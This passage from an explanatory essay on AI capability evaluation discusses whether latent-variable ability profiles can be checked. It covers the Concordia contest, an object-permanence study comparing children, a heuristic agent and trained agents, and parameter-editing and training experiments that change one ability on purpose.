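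The paper reports that persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from a simple baseline agent. The design makes this hard to establish, because every setting except haggling, four of the five, is tagged as needing persuasion in the published list. If the tags were the same for every scenario in a setting, the results could not distinguish being good at persuasion from doing better when not haggling. Similarly, only the pub setting has the tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks, so the results could not separate those three abilities from each other or from the setting itself.

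Smith and colleagues also had the agents' code and a language model's ratings of each agent's behaviour for traits such as fairness and empathy, which could have helped to check the estimates. They report that these ratings were associated with higher scores. Comparing the estimated abilities with ratings of the matching traits, such as persuasiveness, would have been a more useful check on the profiles.

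### Is an explanation worth a loss in accuracy?

Evaluators who want an ability profile may have to accept worse predictions, because XGBoost can learn almost any pattern in how demands affect results and a layout can't.

The best reason to accept the estimates is that people can test and use them. If the layout attributes an agent's failures to poor memory, a developer can run a separate memory test and work on memory if the test confirms the weakness. A layout may also predict better when demands exceed the tested range. If the furthest reward in the data is at distance 5, XGBoost will usually predict the same chance of success at 10 as at 5, because its trees cannot split beyond that point. A layout predicts that the chance keeps falling, which is more plausible.

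But many users mainly want to know when an agent will fail. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system that fails predictably is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. Someone who accepts this has a good reason to use whichever method predicts best. If the layout predicts worse than another method given the same demands, that also suggests its formula has missed something and its explanation is incomplete. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, as it would be for the developer working on agent 23's platforms.

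It makes sense to fit both the layout and XGBoost. For deciding which familiar tasks to give an agent, the more accurate method is better. For explaining failures, XGBoost provides a benchmark. If the layout predicts nearly as well, its few abilities capture most of what the demands can explain, but if it lags far behind, nobody should rely on the profile. In the Concordia contest, the case for the layout is fairly weak even as an explanation, because linear regression predicted about as well and its coefficients also show which tags go with low scores for each agent.

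### Real agents with a known weakness

Evaluators can more easily find independent evidence about an agent if they wrote its program. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a "heuristic" agent that approaches any reward it sees, avoids lava and goes around walls. It can't remember anything it has seen, so it can't have object permanence.

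They ran this agent on 4,202 O-PIAAGETS tasks, along with agents that moved at random and ten that had learned by trial and error. Five of the ten used a training method called PPO, and the other five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict how the arena will change. Thirty children aged four to seven played up to 51 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed when the reward stayed visible and when it was hidden.

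| | Cup: visible | Cup: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Chick: visible | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Heuristic agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| PPO 1 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Hiding the reward made little difference to the children's performance on the grid and chick tasks, but it cut the heuristic agent's success on the grid tasks from 58% to 4%. This is good evidence that the grid tasks need some memory of where the reward went. The heuristic agent still passed 49% of the hidden chick tasks, so passing them is much weaker evidence of object permanence.

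Voudouris and colleagues explain that a battery needs both the chick tasks and the cup and grid tasks, so that an agent with only one of two simple strategies will fail some of them. Going to where the reward was last visible works in the cup and grid tasks but not in the chick tasks with a blackout. Going behind the largest wall works in many chick tasks but not in the cup tasks, which have three equal walls, or the grid tasks, which have none.

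They conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. This means there was no good evidence of the ability in the trained agents, though they may still have had it. Dreamer 3 failed every hidden cup task, but it also failed 99% of those with a visible reward, so its failures on the hidden ones are almost no evidence about its object permanence. The grid tasks are more informative, because its success rate fell from 70% on the visible versions to 6% on the hidden ones. But Dreamer 3 had trained on the visible versions and not on the hidden ones, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop.

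The study compared success rates using regression and did not fit a measurement layout. Its heuristic agent would be a good test for one, because it moves around the arena but certainly lacks object permanence. A layout that gave it a high estimate for object permanence would need fixing.

Separate tests of an ability are another source of independent evidence. Everitt and colleagues used subtasks to predict how well language models would build towers. But a separate test can conflict with a layout without either being wrong. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmarks of isolated skills, such as telling where one object ends and another begins, can't detect an agent's failure to combine those skills. An agent could therefore pass every separate test and still fail a task that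 needs all the skills together.

### Changing an ability on purpose

A more convincing check would be to change one ability and see whether its estimate changes too. If an evaluator blurred the images that an arena agent receives, the agent's estimated visual ability should fall, while its estimated memory and object permanence should stay about the same. If estimated object permanence fell too, the layout would be failing to separate not seeing a reward from not knowing that it still exists.

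Nobody appears to have published a test like this for a latent-variable model of AI abilities. In the closest work, researchers edit language models directly. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove abilities from a small Llama model by changing its parameters. Across 24 target tasks, accuracy fell on all but spatial reasoning, where it rose slightly, and the model's general abilities declined much less. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reports that setting a coding-related group of parameters to zero lowered coding scores, while scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, changed less.

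Both studies measured the effects with task scores, so they don't show whether an ability estimate would also have changed, but they suggest that testing this is feasible. An evaluator could fit the same latent-variable model before and after such an edit, using tasks that played no part in choosing which parameters to change. If the same tasks were used for both, a change in the estimate might only reflect damage to something specific to those tasks, such as the format of the answers.

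Training could provide the opposite test, by improving an ability. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark and training data for AI models that generate video. Its 150 programs each produce 10,000 examples of a task, varying the lighting, camera angle and speed without changing what the task tests. An evaluator could train one copy of a model on this data, leave another copy alone, and check whether the estimate of object permanence rises only for the trained copy. The estimates would have to come from kinds of task not used in the training, because the model might just learn a trick that works on the training tasks.
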